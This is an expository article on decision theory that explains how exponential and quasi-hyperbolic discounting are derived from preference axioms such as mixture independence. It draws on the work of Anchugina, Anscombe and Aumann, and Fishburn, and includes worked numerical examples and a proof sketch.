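# Deriving Exponential and Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting from Mixture Independence

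## Streams, lotteries, mixtures and discount functions

Discounting means giving an outcome less weight the later it arrives. The usual model assigns each outcome a utility, multiplies it by a weight that depends only on the date, and adds up the products. Economists have mostly used two patterns of weights. Under exponential discounting, the weight shrinks by the same proportion with every period of delay. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, it shrinks by a larger proportion between the present and the next period, then by a smaller, constant proportion each period after that.

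Either formula is hard to judge just by looking at it, so several theorists have started with conditions on a person's preferences and proved that anyone who meets them ranks options as if by the formula. Anchugina (2015), in *A simple framework for the axiomatization of exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, does this for both formulas at once by reinterpreting a theorem about uncertainty as a theorem about time. The journal *Theory and Decision* published the final version in 2017.

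### Preferences and the functions that represent them

Time runs in periods 1, 2, …, n. A stream x = (x_1, …, x_n) lists one outcome for each period. A person's preference relation over streams is written ≽, where x ≽ y means that the person finds x at least as good as y. The person strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y, if x ≽ y but not y ≽ x. The person is indifferent between them, written x ~ y, if both x ≽ y and y ≽ x.

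The relation is a weak order when it is complete (the person can compare any two streams) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z). The same relation also defines a ranking of single outcomes. Outcome a is at least as good as outcome b when getting a in every period is at least as good as getting b in every period.

A function U represents the preferences if U(x) ≥ U(y) exactly when x ≽ y. Nobody has to calculate U or feel anything that corresponds to it. A representation theorem lists conditions on ≽, called axioms, and proves that preferences satisfy them if and only if some U of a stated form represents those preferences. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019), in *What are axiomatizations good for?*, describe such a theorem as a link between a decision rule containing theoretical concepts, such as utility, and conditions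 on data that are at least presumably observable.

With finitely many alternatives, preferences can be represented by a utility function if and only if they form a weak order. But many different functions represent the same preferences. If the outcomes are ranked good, middling and bad, the utilities 3, 2 and 0 represent the ranking, and so do 10, 2 and 0. Discounting needs more than a ranking, because it adds utilities across periods. Suppose two periods have equal weight, and compare "good then bad" with "middling twice". The totals are 3 and 4 with the first set of utilities, so middling twice is better, but they are 10 and 4 with the second, so it is worse. Adding utilities over time therefore makes sense only if the relative sizes of the differences between them are fixed. The only change then allowed is a positive affine transformation, which replaces u by Au + B with A positive, as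 in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Lotteries are a convenient way to get utilities that are fixed to this degree.

### Lotteries and mixtures

A lottery is a probability distribution over prizes. If the only prizes are $100 and nothing, the chance of winning $100 fully describes a lottery. Let x be the lottery where this chance is 0.8 and y the lottery where it is 0.2. The mixture xλy first selects x with probability λ or y with probability 1−λ, then plays the selected lottery. This mixture is also a lottery over the same prizes. For λ = ¼, its chance of $100 is ¼ × 0.8 + ¾ × 0.2 = 0.35.

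A mixture set is any set in which this kind of combining is possible and obeys three rules:

- x1y = x: a mixture that is all x is x.
- xλy = y(1−λ)x: the order in which one writes the ingredients does not matter.
- (xμy)λy = x(λμ)y: mixing in more of y merely dilutes x.

The example satisfies the last rule. Mixing x and y half and half gives a chance of 0.5, and mixing the result half and half with y gives 0.35. Mixing x and y directly in the proportions ¼ and ¾ also gives 0.35. Lotteries are the main case, but the definition also covers others, such as the points of an interval combined by weighted averages.

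A utility function u is mixture linear if the utility of a mixture is the same weighted average of the utilities mixed: u(xλy) = λu(x) + (1−λ)u(y). With u($100) = 1 and u(nothing) = 0, mixture linearity makes the utility of each lottery equal to its chance of $100, so the mixture above has utility 0.35. Squaring the chance would rank these lotteries in the same order, but the squared version is not mixture linear, because the mixture would have utility 0.1225 while the weighted average of its ingredients' utilities would be 0.19. Mixture linearity therefore rules out the squared version and fixes the scale. It also lets us measure the utility of other prizes. If a person is indifferent between $40 for certain and a 0.6 chance of $100, then u($40) = 0.6.

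John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 that a mixture linear function u represents a person's preferences over lotteries if those preferences satisfy three conditions. They must form a weak order, they must be continuous in a certain sense, and the preference between two lotteries must not change when one mixes each with the same third lottery in the same proportion. The person then ranks lotteries by expected utility, and u is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

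### Reading states as periods

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's setting, all the probabilities are given. In 1963, Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann added uncertainty for which no probabilities are given. Their model has a set of states of the world, exactly one of which will turn out to be true, and acts, each of which assigns a lottery to every state. HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* compares an act to a bet on a horse race that pays out in roulette tickets instead of cash. The bettor knows the roulette odds but has to form an opinion about the horse's chances. To mix two acts, one mixes their lotteries separately in each state.

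An act is a list of lotteries with one entry per state. Anscombe and Aumann used axioms on preferences between acts to derive a mixture linear utility for the lotteries and a set of weights on the states, which serve as the person's subjective probabilities. The person ranks acts by the weighted sum of the utilities. Anchugina uses the fact that the algebra does not depend on what the states represent, so they can be read as periods, which makes each act a stream.

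| Choice under uncertainty | Choice over time |
|---|---|
| State of the world | Period |
| Act: a lottery for each state | Stream: a lottery for each period |
| Mixing acts state by state | Mixing streams period by period |
| Subjective probability of a state | Weight of a period |

Suppose one stream offers a 0.8 chance of $100 in period 1 and a 0.2 chance in period 2, and another offers chances of 0.4 and 0.6. Their half-and-half mixture offers a 0.6 chance in period 1 and a 0.4 chance in period 2. The theorem carries over mathematically, so streams are ranked by a sum of terms w(t)u(x_t), with the same u in every period. Anchugina herself questions whether its axioms are as reasonable for time as for uncertainty, since only one horse wins the race whereas every period arrives.

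### Two discount functions

Subjective probabilities add up to one. For periods there is no reason to insist on that total, and only the ratios between the weights affect the ranking. Provided that period 1 counts at all, one can divide every weight by the first and write the sum as

U(x) = D(1)u(x_1) + D(2)u(x_2) + … + D(n)u(x_n), with D(1) = 1.

Here D is the discount function and u is the period utility, the value of an outcome within one period. If u is mixture linear, Anchugina calls U a discounted expected utility function. Under exponential discounting, D(t) = δ^(t−1), where 0 < δ < 1. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, D(1) = 1 and D(t) = βδ^(t−1) from period 2 on, where 0 < β ≤ 1. The two are the same when β = 1. The table gives the weights for δ = 0.95, with β = 1 for the exponential case and β = 0.7 for the quasi-hyperbolic one.

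| Period | Exponential weight | As a share of the previous weight | Quasi-hyperbolic weight | As a share of the previous weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 2 | 0.950 | 0.95 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| 3 | 0.903 | 0.95 | 0.632 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.857 | 0.95 | 0.600 | 0.95 |

The share of weight lost at each step matters more than the weights themselves. In the exponential case, the weight falls by 5% at every step. In the quasi-hyperbolic case, it falls by 33.5% from the present to the next period and by 5% at every later step, so β cancels out of all comparisons among future periods.

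The result is present bias, a greater reluctance to wait when the earlier of two rewards is immediate. Suppose a person with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95 can have either 1 unit of utility now or 1.2 units next period, with zero utility in all other periods. The later reward is worth 1.2 × 0.665 = 0.798, so the person takes 1 now. If both rewards are delayed by one period, the 1 unit in period 2 is worth 0.665 and the 1.2 units in period 3 are worth 1.2 × 0.632 = 0.758, so the person prefers to wait. Any later reward between about 1.05 and 1.50 units would produce the same reversal. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.95 waits in both cases (1.14 against 1, then 1.083 against 0.95). For any δ, an exponential discounter's preference stays the same, because the delay multiplies the values of both rewards by δ.

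Laibson (2010) gives a more everyday example in *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. He asks his audience to choose between a 15-minute massage now and a 20-minute massage in an hour, and then to choose again with both massages delayed by a week. Someone who picks the shorter massage in the first choice and the longer one in the second shows the preference reversal.

The person makes both comparisons at one moment, before anything has happened. If the person applies the same weights again when period 2 arrives, treating it as the new present, they prefer 1 unit at once to 1.2 units a period later and abandon the earlier plan to wait. This reversal is called dynamic inconsistency. In *Axiomatization and Measurement of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, Montiel Olea and Strzalecki (2014) state axioms for the initial ranking and take no position on how it changes later. Likewise,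 ≽ here is the initial ranking, with no assumption about how it changes later.

### Where the formulas came from

Paul Samuelson introduced exponential discounting in 1937, more or less in passing. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet 2021) shows that he was trying to measure the utility of income. People's purchases at various prices reveal only the order of their preferences, and he also wanted the size of the differences. He imagined observing a person spread a sum of money over time at a known rate of interest, and assumed that the person maximises the integral of U(x)e^(−πt), where x is the rate of spending at time t and π is a constant discount rate. He called this assumption "completely arbitrary". The integral is the continuous-time counterpart of the exponential sum, with δ = e^(−π). Under this assumption, the observed pattern of spending determines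 U up to scale and origin.

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, gave the exponential formula a different kind of foundation by deriving impatience from postulates about how a consumer ranks infinite consumption programmes. Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, introduced the quasi-hyperbolic weights to model altruism between generations rather than individual choice.

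In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), Laibson applied the β and δ weights to a single person, whose present and future selves disagree about saving, and called them quasi-hyperbolic. Psychologists had found that people and animals discount roughly along a hyperbola, with an outcome τ periods away receiving the weight (1 + ατ)^(−γ/α), where α and γ are positive constants. The quasi-hyperbolic weights approximate this curve, keep its steep initial drop, and are far easier to work with. The accuracy of the approximation depends on the horizon. With the parameters Laibson chose for his graph, the hyperbola falls to about 0.56 after one period and 0.50 after ten, while the quasi-hyperbolic weights, with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, are about 0.59 and 0.54.

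Takashi Hayashi published axioms for the quasi-hyperbolic weights in 2003, as did Montiel Olea and Strzalecki in 2014. Anchugina derives both exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting from Anscombe and Aumann's common base, for finite and infinite horizons. She also covers semi-hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate can keep falling over the first T periods before becoming constant.

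### What axioms add to a formula

One may question the value of axiomatising a discount function. A representation theorem shows that the axioms and the formula are equivalent, so they fit any body of data equally well. Gilboa and colleagues, who prove such theorems themselves, point out that if 78% of the people in a data set behave consistently with utility maximisation, then the same 78% behave consistently with the equivalent axioms, so an economist who only wants predictions gains nothing from the axioms.

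Gilboa and colleagues answer that axioms help people to argue. Few people have a view on whether their weights follow δ^(t−1), but most can say whether delaying two options by a month should change which one they want. That is close to asking whether they accept stationarity, the axiom that separates exponential from quasi-hyperbolic weights. Gilboa and colleagues think such arguments matter most where direct tests are not feasible. Much of discounting is hard to test directly, because an experimenter can vary a delay of a week but hardly one of thirty years.

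Axioms also help identify which assumption fails when choices contradict the exponential formula, which the formula alone does not show. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, single out stationarity as the most critical empirical condition in Koopmans' model, and note that one can obtain quasi-hyperbolic discounting by generalising it, which leaves the additive form in place.

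The case is probably weaker for quasi-hyperbolic than for exponential discounting. Gilboa and colleagues expect axioms to be more compelling when they describe rational behaviour than a particular lapse from it, and many economists regard present bias as a lapse. Anyone who reads the axioms for β and δ is unlikely to adopt them as a guide to their own choices. The axioms are still useful to experimenters, who can test them one at a time.

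## Choosing what the preferences compare

A theorist has to decide which objects the person ranks before stating any axiom. The four main candidates in work on discounting are single dated rewards, streams of sure outcomes, streams of lotteries, and lotteries over whole streams. This choice determines which attitudes the preferences can express and which numbers in the discounting formula are meaningful.

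### Dated rewards

The simplest object to compare is a pair (x, t), a promise of prize x in period t and nothing in any other period. Fishburn and Rubinstein (1982), in *Time Preference*, axiomatised exponential discounting for such pairs, where the prizes are sums of money from zero upwards. The axioms require the ranking to be a continuous weak order. More money must be better at any given date, and a positive sum must be better sooner than later. Adding the same delay to two equally good rewards must leave them equally good.

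Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Choice Over Time*, draw attention to the wording of the resulting theorem. For any δ between 0 and 1, there is an increasing function u such that the person ranks the pairs by δ^(t−1)u(x). Because u can be adjusted to fit any δ, the theorem does not identify a particular δ as the person's own.

The reason is that raising non-negative numbers to the same positive power leaves their order unchanged. Suppose δ^(t−1)u(x) represents the preferences, and choose some other discount factor δ′. Let k = ln δ′/ln δ, which is positive and makes δ^k equal to δ′. Then

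[δ^(t−1)u(x)]^k = (δ′)^(t−1)v(x), where v(x) = u(x)^k.

The right-hand side ranks the pairs as before, with the new discount factor. For example, a person with δ = 0.9 and u(x) = x is indifferent between $90 now and $100 next period. With δ′ = 0.81 and v(x) = x², the two rewards are worth 90² = 8,100 and 0.81 × 100² = 8,100, so the person is still indifferent. Someone who observes only choices between dated rewards therefore can't tell whether this person discounts utility by 10% or 19% a period.

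Manzini and Mariotti show that one can remove δ altogether. For positive prizes, taking logarithms and dividing by −ln δ turns the formula into w(x) − t, for a suitable function w. This leaves only a rate of exchange between money and delay. In the example, a prize must be about 11% larger to make up for one period of waiting.

The same transformation works for quasi-hyperbolic weights, since the power k turns β into β^k. The parameters β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95 with utility u give the same ranking of dated rewards as β = 0.49 and δ = 0.9025 with utility u². One can still infer from the ranking that β is below 1, because stationarity then fails. Given a wide enough range of prizes, one can also infer the ratio of ln β to ln δ, which is about 7 for both sets of parameters. Under either set, the step from the present to the next period therefore discounts a reward as much as about eight later steps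 do.

### Sure streams

When a person can receive something in several periods, the formula adds discounted utilities, and raising each term to a power can change which sum is larger. Suppose one stream pays $100 in each of periods 1 and 2, and another pays $150 in period 1 and nothing in period 2. With δ = 0.9 and u(x) = x, the first stream is worth 190 and the second 150. With δ = 0.81 and u(x) = x², they are worth 18,100 and 22,500. Two people with these parameters therefore choose different streams, even though they rank all single dated rewards the same way. Benoît and Ok (2007), in *Delay aversion*, note that for exponential discounters who rank consumption streams, preferences determine δ uniquely and u up to a positive affine transformation.

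Even a unique δ is a poor measure of patience by itself. Benoît and Ok give an example in which the person with the lower discount factor looks more patient to an observer. Two people each divide a fixed sum over time. One has u(x) = x and the higher discount factor, and the other has u(x) = √x and the lower one. The first spends everything at once, because a dollar is worth most in the first period no matter how many have already been spent there. The second spreads the money over time and, with $100, two periods and δ = 0.9, spends about $55 now and $45 next period.

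Sure streams involve no risk, so u here describes only how willing a person is to accept less in one period for more in another. Montiel Olea and Strzalecki, who work with sure streams, stress that this willingness is conceptually distinct from risk aversion. Their approach needs a set of outcomes without gaps, such as amounts of a divisible good. If the only outcomes were good and bad, three periods would allow just eight streams. An exponential discounter's preference would depend on the size of δ only when comparing (good, bad, bad) with (bad, good, good). That preference would show only whether δ is above or below about 0.618, the value at which δ + δ² equals 1.

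### Streams of lotteries

Two prizes, good and bad, are enough because lotteries between them provide every intermediate level of utility. We can set u(good) = 1 and u(bad) = 0, then look for the chance p of good in period 1 that a person finds exactly as attractive as a certain good in period 2, with bad in all other periods. Under discounted expected utility, p = D(2), which equals δ for an exponential discounter.

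This convenience has a drawback, which the textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) lists among the limitations of discounted expected utility. The curvature of u that produces risk aversion also determines how readily a person shifts consumption between periods. If u(x) = √x, an even chance of $100 or nothing has utility 5, so the person would accept $25 for certain instead. If two periods have equal weight, the same person must also be indifferent between $100 in one of them and $25 in each. The formula therefore cannot describe someone who dislikes gambles but doesn't mind an uneven income. Comparing streams of lotteries does not itself impose this restriction, since one could rank them by a rule that uses separate functions for risk and time.

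The objects do leave out something else, namely how the results in different periods go together.

### One coin or two

*Intertemporal Correlation Aversion* (Rohde and Yu, 2022) compares three gambles over two periods. In the first, a single toss of a fair coin decides whether a person gets the stream (good, good) or (bad, bad). In the second, a separate toss decides the outcome in each period. In the third, which the table also includes, one toss gives opposite results in the two periods.

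| Gamble | Good, good | Good, bad | Bad, good | Bad, bad | Chance of good in period 1 | Chance of good in period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One toss for both periods | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| A separate toss for each period | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ½ | ½ |
| One toss, opposite results | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ |

The three gambles differ, but each gives an even chance of good in period 1 and an even chance of good in period 2. They are therefore the same stream of lotteries, and preferences over such streams cannot rank one above another. *Dynamic Programming* gives a version with higher stakes, in which an employer pays either $10,000 or $1 a day. If the employer tosses a coin every morning, the good and bad days roughly balance out, but if one toss settles the pay for every day, the employee faces an even chance of earning $1 a day forever.

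A person has correlation indifference if they consider any two gambles equally good when both give the same lottery in every period. Anyone who maximises the expected value of a discounted sum of utilities is correlation indifferent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the terms are correlated. Suppose fair coin tosses decide whether a person gets utility 1 or 0 in each of two periods, and there is no discounting. If one toss gives both periods the same result, total utility is 2 or 0. With separate tosses it is 2, 1 or 0, and with opposite results it is always 1. The expected total is 1 in all three cases.

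Rohde and Yu trace the attitude to the order in which a person does the calculation. Someone who first finds the sure amount equivalent to each period's lottery, and then discounts these amounts, never looks at the correlation. Someone who first works out the present value of each possible stream, and then weighs up the risk, can take it into account. Suppose a person maximises the expected square root of total utility. The three gambles are then worth about 0.71, 0.85 and 1, so this person likes them better the less the good periods coincide. (Rohde and Yu's subjects did, on average, dislike positive correlation.)

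For an expected-utility maximiser, correlation indifference also forces utility to be additive. Let U(x, y) be the utility of getting x in period 1 and y in period 2. Indifference between one toss for both periods and one toss with opposite results requires

½U(good, good) + ½U(bad, bad) = ½U(good, bad) + ½U(bad, good).

Rearranging gives U(good, good) − U(bad, good) = U(good, bad) − U(bad, bad). An improvement in period 1 is therefore worth the same whatever happens in period 2. If this holds for every pair of outcomes, U is a sum of functions, one for each period. Fishburn proved a result of this kind for any number of components in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*. The functions in the sum may differ from period to period, so correlation indifference alone does not produce a discount function.

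### Lotteries over whole streams

A person can distinguish one toss from two if the objects are probability distributions over entire streams. Epstein (1983) uses these objects in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty* and points out that additive utility imposes indifference to correlation. In this larger set, a theorist can state that indifference as a condition, which an experimenter can then reject. Epstein derived exponential weights in this setting, and Hayashi later derived quasi-hyperbolic ones, both with extra axioms that separate the periods.

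Even these objects don't record when the person learns the result. Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gives an example with consumption of 1, then 5, then either 10 or 0 with equal chances. The person may learn the last amount in the second period or only in the third. The distribution over streams is the same either way, so Stanca uses richer objects, called temporal lotteries, to record the difference. In the coin gambles, a single toss at the start resolves everything early, and a person might value that information while disliking the correlation. The gambles differ in correlation alone only if all the coins land at the start.

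### Two kinds of mixture

A theorist who works with streams of lotteries need not take a view on correlation, because the lotteries in different periods can be read as independent draws. An even chance of a good outcome in each of two periods then means two separate coin tosses, and a single toss that decides both periods is not among the objects ranked. Anchugina relates her setting to Epstein's and Hayashi's in this way, describing it as the part of their larger set that contains only independent draws.

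Mixture independence differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, even when theirs is applied to streams instead of prizes, because it mixes streams period by period, while theirs uses probability mixtures. A half-and-half probability mixture of (good, good) and (bad, bad) is the one-coin gamble, in which a single toss selects a stream and the person receives the whole of it. The period-by-period mixture is the two-coin gamble, in which a new toss in each period decides which stream supplies that period's outcome.

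In the one-coin gamble, a good result in period 1 guarantees a good result in period 2, so the two draws are not independent. Mixing two pairs of independent draws can therefore produce a pair that is not independent, which means the set of such pairs is not closed under probability mixing. The two kinds of mixing agree when the streams differ in only one period, because mixing then creates no correlation between periods.

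A person can satisfy ordinary independence over lotteries on streams and still violate mixture independence. Suppose a medicine works only if the patient takes a dose in each of two periods, and the patient wants to maximise the chance that it works. If the chances of getting the doses are p and q, and the draws are independent, the medicine works with probability pq. Let x be a dose in period 1 only and y a dose in period 2 only. Both are useless, so the patient is indifferent between them. Now mix each half and half with z, another stream with a dose in period 1 only:

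- With probability mixing, the patient gets exactly one dose in every case. Both mixtures are useless, and the indifference survives.
- With period-by-period mixing, x and z again give a dose in period 1 only. But y and z give an even chance of a dose in each period, so the medicine works with probability ¼. The patient now strictly prefers the mixture that contains y.

The patient maximises expected utility, but the utility function is not a sum over periods. Fishburn axiomatises preferences of this general type in *Multilinear Expected Utility*. A person with such preferences ranks independent lotteries by the expected value of a function u(x_1, …, x_n) that need not be additive. Expected utility and independent draws therefore do not guarantee a discounted sum.

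Conversely, mixture independence can hold among independent draws while ordinary independence fails in the larger set. For example, someone might take the expected sum of utilities and subtract a penalty whenever the periods are correlated. The penalty never applies to independent draws, but probability mixing can create correlation, which triggers it.

With correlation indifference, ordinary independence implies mixture independence. Suppose a person finds x at least as good as y. By ordinary independence, the probability mixture of x with z is at least as good as that of y with z in the same proportions. Each probability mixture gives the same lottery in every period as the corresponding period-by-period mixture, so a correlation-indifferent person finds the two equally good. Hence xλz is at least as good as yλz. The same steps in reverse prove the converse, so mixture independence holds.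 Ordinary independence alone does not separate the periods. As Anchugina explains, this is why Epstein and Hayashi need further axioms where she needs only one.

The table compares the four sets of objects, with the last column assuming exponential discounting.

| Objects ranked | Example | Attitudes that preferences can show | What the objects leave out | What preferences identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
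| Dated rewards | $100 in period 2 | Impatience, present bias | Spreading over time, risk | A rate of exchange between prize and delay; δ is arbitrary |
| Sure streams | $100 in each of two periods | Also willingness to shift consumption between periods | Risk | δ, and u up to scale and origin, if outcomes have no gaps |
| Streams of lotteries | An even chance of $100 in each of two periods | Also attitude to risk within a period | Correlation between periods | δ, and u up to scale and origin, with one u for both risk and time |
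| Lotteries over whole streams | One toss for $100 in both periods or nothing in either | Also attitude to correlation | When the person learns the result | The same δ and u, with correlation indifference open to test |

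## Deriving a weighted sum of utilities from mixture independence

When streams of lotteries are mixed period by period, five axioms yield a weighted sum of utilities. Anchugina states them for a finite number of periods, n. An infinite horizon needs a sixth axiom to keep the sum finite. In the table, X is the set of possible outcomes in a period, g and b are two of them, and x, y and z are any streams. As before, comparing two single outcomes means comparing the streams that give each of them in every period.

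| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | ≽ is complete and transitive | The person can compare any two streams, and the comparisons fit together into one ranking |
| Non-triviality | (g, …, g) ≻ (b, …, b) for some g and b in X | Some outcome is strictly better than some other when each fills all n periods |
| Mixture independence | x ≽ y if and only if xλz ≽ yλz, for every z and every λ strictly between 0 and 1 | Mixing two streams with the same third stream in the same proportion leaves the preference between them unchanged |
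| Mixture continuity | The sets {α : xαz ≽ y} and {α : y ≽ xαz} are closed | If mixtures of x and z are at least as good as y at proportions arbitrarily close to α, so is the mixture at α itself, and the same goes for "at least as bad" |
| Monotonicity | If x_t ≽ y_t for every t, then x ≽ y | A stream with an outcome at least as good in every period is at least as good overall |

The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a mixture-linear function u, not constant, and weights w(1), …, w(n), none negative and at least one positive, such that

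x ≽ y exactly when w(1)u(x_1) + … + w(n)u(x_n) ≥ w(1)u(y_1) + … + w(n)u(y_n).

The theorem also shows that if u′ and w′ represent the same preferences in this way, then u = cu′ + d for some positive c and some d, and w(t) = kw′(t) with the same positive k in every period. One can therefore change the scale and origin of utility, or multiply all the weights by a common factor, but the person's preferences determine the ratio between any two positive weights.

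A weighted sum U(x) satisfies the axioms. Because u is mixture linear, U(xλz) − U(yλz) = λ[U(x) − U(y)]. Mixing with z shrinks the difference between x and y but cannot change its sign, so mixture independence holds. As α rises from 0 to 1, U(xαz) changes linearly from U(z) to U(x), so the values of α for which U(xαz) ≥ U(y) form a closed interval, possibly empty. Monotonicity holds because no weight is negative, and non-triviality holds because u varies and some weight is positive.

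The other direction, from the axioms to the sum, needs a longer proof. The one below mostly follows Peter Fishburn's *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970), reading his states of the world as periods, and adapts one step from Anchugina's own proof for infinitely many periods. Anchugina does not write out the proof for finitely many periods, but notes that it can be put together from a later book by Fishburn and from Ryan's *Generalizations of SEU* (subjective expected utility) (2009).

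### A scale for whole streams

Non-triviality gives us two outcomes, a good one g and a bad one b. Let G be the stream with g in every period and B the stream with b in every period, so that G ≻ B. These two streams fix the scale on which we measure all others. The value of any other stream is the proportion of G in a mixture of G and B that the person finds as good as that stream.

If a stream x is no better than G and no worse than B, then some proportion α makes GαB exactly as good as x. The proportions at which GαB is at least as good as x form a set that contains 1, and those at which x is at least as good as GαB form a set that contains 0. Together the two sets cover the interval from 0 to 1, because the person can compare any two streams. Mixture continuity makes both sets closed. Two non-empty closed sets cannot cover an interval without sharing a point, and at a shared point the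 person is indifferent between GαB and x.

Only one proportion α makes the mixture GαB exactly as good as a given stream x, because by mixture independence a larger share of G always makes a better mixture. If α is greater than β, mixing GαB with more B produces GβB. Since GαB is better than B, adding more B makes the mixture worse. Each stream x between B and G therefore has a unique proportion, which we can call U(x), and a better stream has a higher one. On this scale, U(B) = 0 and U(G) = 1.

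This function is mixture linear. Suppose x is as good as GpB and y is as good as GqB. By mixture independence, replacing an ingredient of a mixture with something equally good makes no difference, so

xλy ~ (GpB)λ(GqB) = G(λp + (1−λ)q)B.

The last equality follows from the rules for mixture sets, which give the total weight on G in the double mixture. Hence U(xλy) = λU(x) + (1−λ)U(y).

If a stream x is better than G, there is a proportion γ at which xγB is exactly as good as G, so U(x) = 1/γ by mixture linearity. For instance, if a half-and-half mixture of x with B is as good as G, then x has the value 2. A stream worse than B gets a negative value, calculated from the mixture of it with G that is as good as B. Fishburn checks that the values found in these ways are consistent, so U covers all streams and remains mixture linear. He also shows that any other mixture-linear function representing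 the same preferences is a positive affine transformation of U.

Mongin (2001), in *A note on mixture sets in decision theory*, traces this general approach to Israel Herstein and John Milnor, who introduced mixture sets in 1953 to clarify the algebra of von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility. The argument so far treats a stream as a single object and would work equally well for lotteries. Streams differ from lotteries because we mix them separately in each period.

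### Splitting the value into periods

Since U(B) = 0, mixing a stream x with B multiplies its value by λ: U(xλB) = λU(x). U is also additive. If two streams differ from B in separate periods, the stream that combines both changes has a value equal to the sum of their values.

With three periods, compare the streams (x_1, b, b) and (b, x_2, b) with the stream (x_1, x_2, b), which contains both changes. Mix the first two half and half. Period 1 then holds a half-and-half mixture of x_1 and b, period 2 holds one of x_2 and b, and period 3 holds b. Now mix (x_1, x_2, b) half and half with B. The result is the same stream, period by period. Mixture linearity gives its value in two ways:

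½U(x_1, b, b) + ½U(b, x_2, b) = ½U(x_1, x_2, b) + ½U(B).

Because U(B) = 0, doubling both sides gives U(x_1, x_2, b) = U(x_1, b, b) + U(b, x_2, b). Repeating the argument with (x_1, x_2, b) and (b, b, x_3) adds period 3, and so on for any finite number of periods.

Write U_t(a) for the value of the stream that has a in period t and b in all other periods. Then

U(x) = U_1(x_1) + U_2(x_2) + … + U_n(x_n).

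Each U_t is also mixture linear, because mixing two streams that equal b in every period except t mixes their outcomes in period t and leaves the rest at b.

Fishburn reaches the same sum in one step by taking an equal mixture of n streams, each of which differs from a reference stream in only one period. This works for ordinary lotteries, but Mongin shows that the three rules for mixture sets do not guarantee that a mixture of three or more elements is well defined. One of his examples satisfies all three rules and has just three elements, where any mixture of two equals one of them: x and y give y, y and z give z, and x and z give x. The result of mixing all three equally then depends on the order. Mixing x and y first gives y, and adding z gives z, but mixing y and z first gives z, and adding x gives x. The derivation above avoids this problem because it adds one period at a time and so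 uses only mixtures of two streams.

### One utility function for every period

The proof has not yet used monotonicity, without which the functions U_1, …, U_n could be unrelated. Let u(a) be the value of the stream that has a in every period. This u is mixture linear, ranks single outcomes correctly, and satisfies u(b) = 0 and u(g) = 1.

Take an outcome a between b and g, and suppose u(a) = 0.3. Then a is as good as a mixture of g and b with a 0.3 share of g, when each fills all the periods. Put a in period t of some stream, then replace it with that mixture and leave the other periods alone. By monotonicity, the new stream is at least as good as the old one and also at least as bad, so the person is indifferent. It follows that

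U_t(a) = 0.3 × U_t(g) + 0.7 × U_t(b) = 0.3 × U_t(g),

because U_t(b) is the value of B, which is zero. The same reasoning gives U_t(a) = u(a)U_t(g) for any value of u(a) between 0 and 1. For outcomes better than g or worse than b, one makes g or b the equivalent of a mixture instead, and the formula stays the same.

Now let w(t) = U_t(g), the value of having the good outcome in period t alone. Monotonicity also guarantees that w(t) is not negative, since replacing b with g in one period cannot make a stream worse. Substituting into the sum gives

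U(x) = w(1)u(x_1) + w(2)u(x_2) + … + w(n)u(x_n).

The weights add up to U(G) = 1, so at least one of them is positive, and this completes the derivation.

Anchugina uses monotonicity earlier. She first turns each stream of outcomes into a list of utilities, which is valid only if two outcomes with the same utility are interchangeable in every period. Her derivation is shorter, but Fishburn's makes it easier to see what follows from the other axioms without monotonicity.

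### A two-period case

Suppose there are two periods, and each offers some chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. A stream is a pair (p, q), where p is the chance in period 1 and q is the chance in period 2. Let g be $100 for certain and b be nothing, so that G = (1, 1) and B = (0, 0). We ask the person only what chance of $100, offered in both periods, would be as good as $100 for certain in period 1 and nothing in period 2. Suppose the answer is 0.6.

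The stream (0.6, 0.6) is the mixture of G and B with a 0.6 share of G, so U(1, 0) = 0.6. To find U(0, 1), mix (1, 0) and (0, 1) half and half. The mixture is (0.5, 0.5), which has the value 0.5. Half of 0.6 plus half of U(0, 1) must therefore equal 0.5, so U(0, 1) = 0.4. The weights are w(1) = 0.6 and w(2) = 0.4, and for every stream of this kind

U(p, q) = 0.6p + 0.4q.

That one answer is enough to rank every pair of chances. The stream (0.8, 0.2) is worth 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56, so it is as good as a 56% chance in both periods. The stream (0.4, 0.6) is worth 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48, so the person prefers (0.8, 0.2). The half-and-half mixture of the two, (0.6, 0.4), is worth 0.52, midway between them.

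Ryan remarks that Anscombe and Aumann's representation theorem needs little more than the simple geometry of expected utility. One can draw that geometry here on a square with p along one side and q along the other. Equally good streams lie on a straight line, and all such lines are parallel. Wherever the person starts, they would give up two percentage points of chance in period 1 for three in period 2.

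We add a third prize, $40, again with u($40) = 0.6, so getting $40 in both periods is exactly as good as getting $100 in period 1 alone. By monotonicity, the same utility applies to each period separately, so getting $40 in period 2 alone has utility 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

Dividing the weights by w(1) gives D(1) = 1 and D(2) = 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The person would accept a two-in-three chance of $100 in period 1 instead of a certain $100 in period 2.

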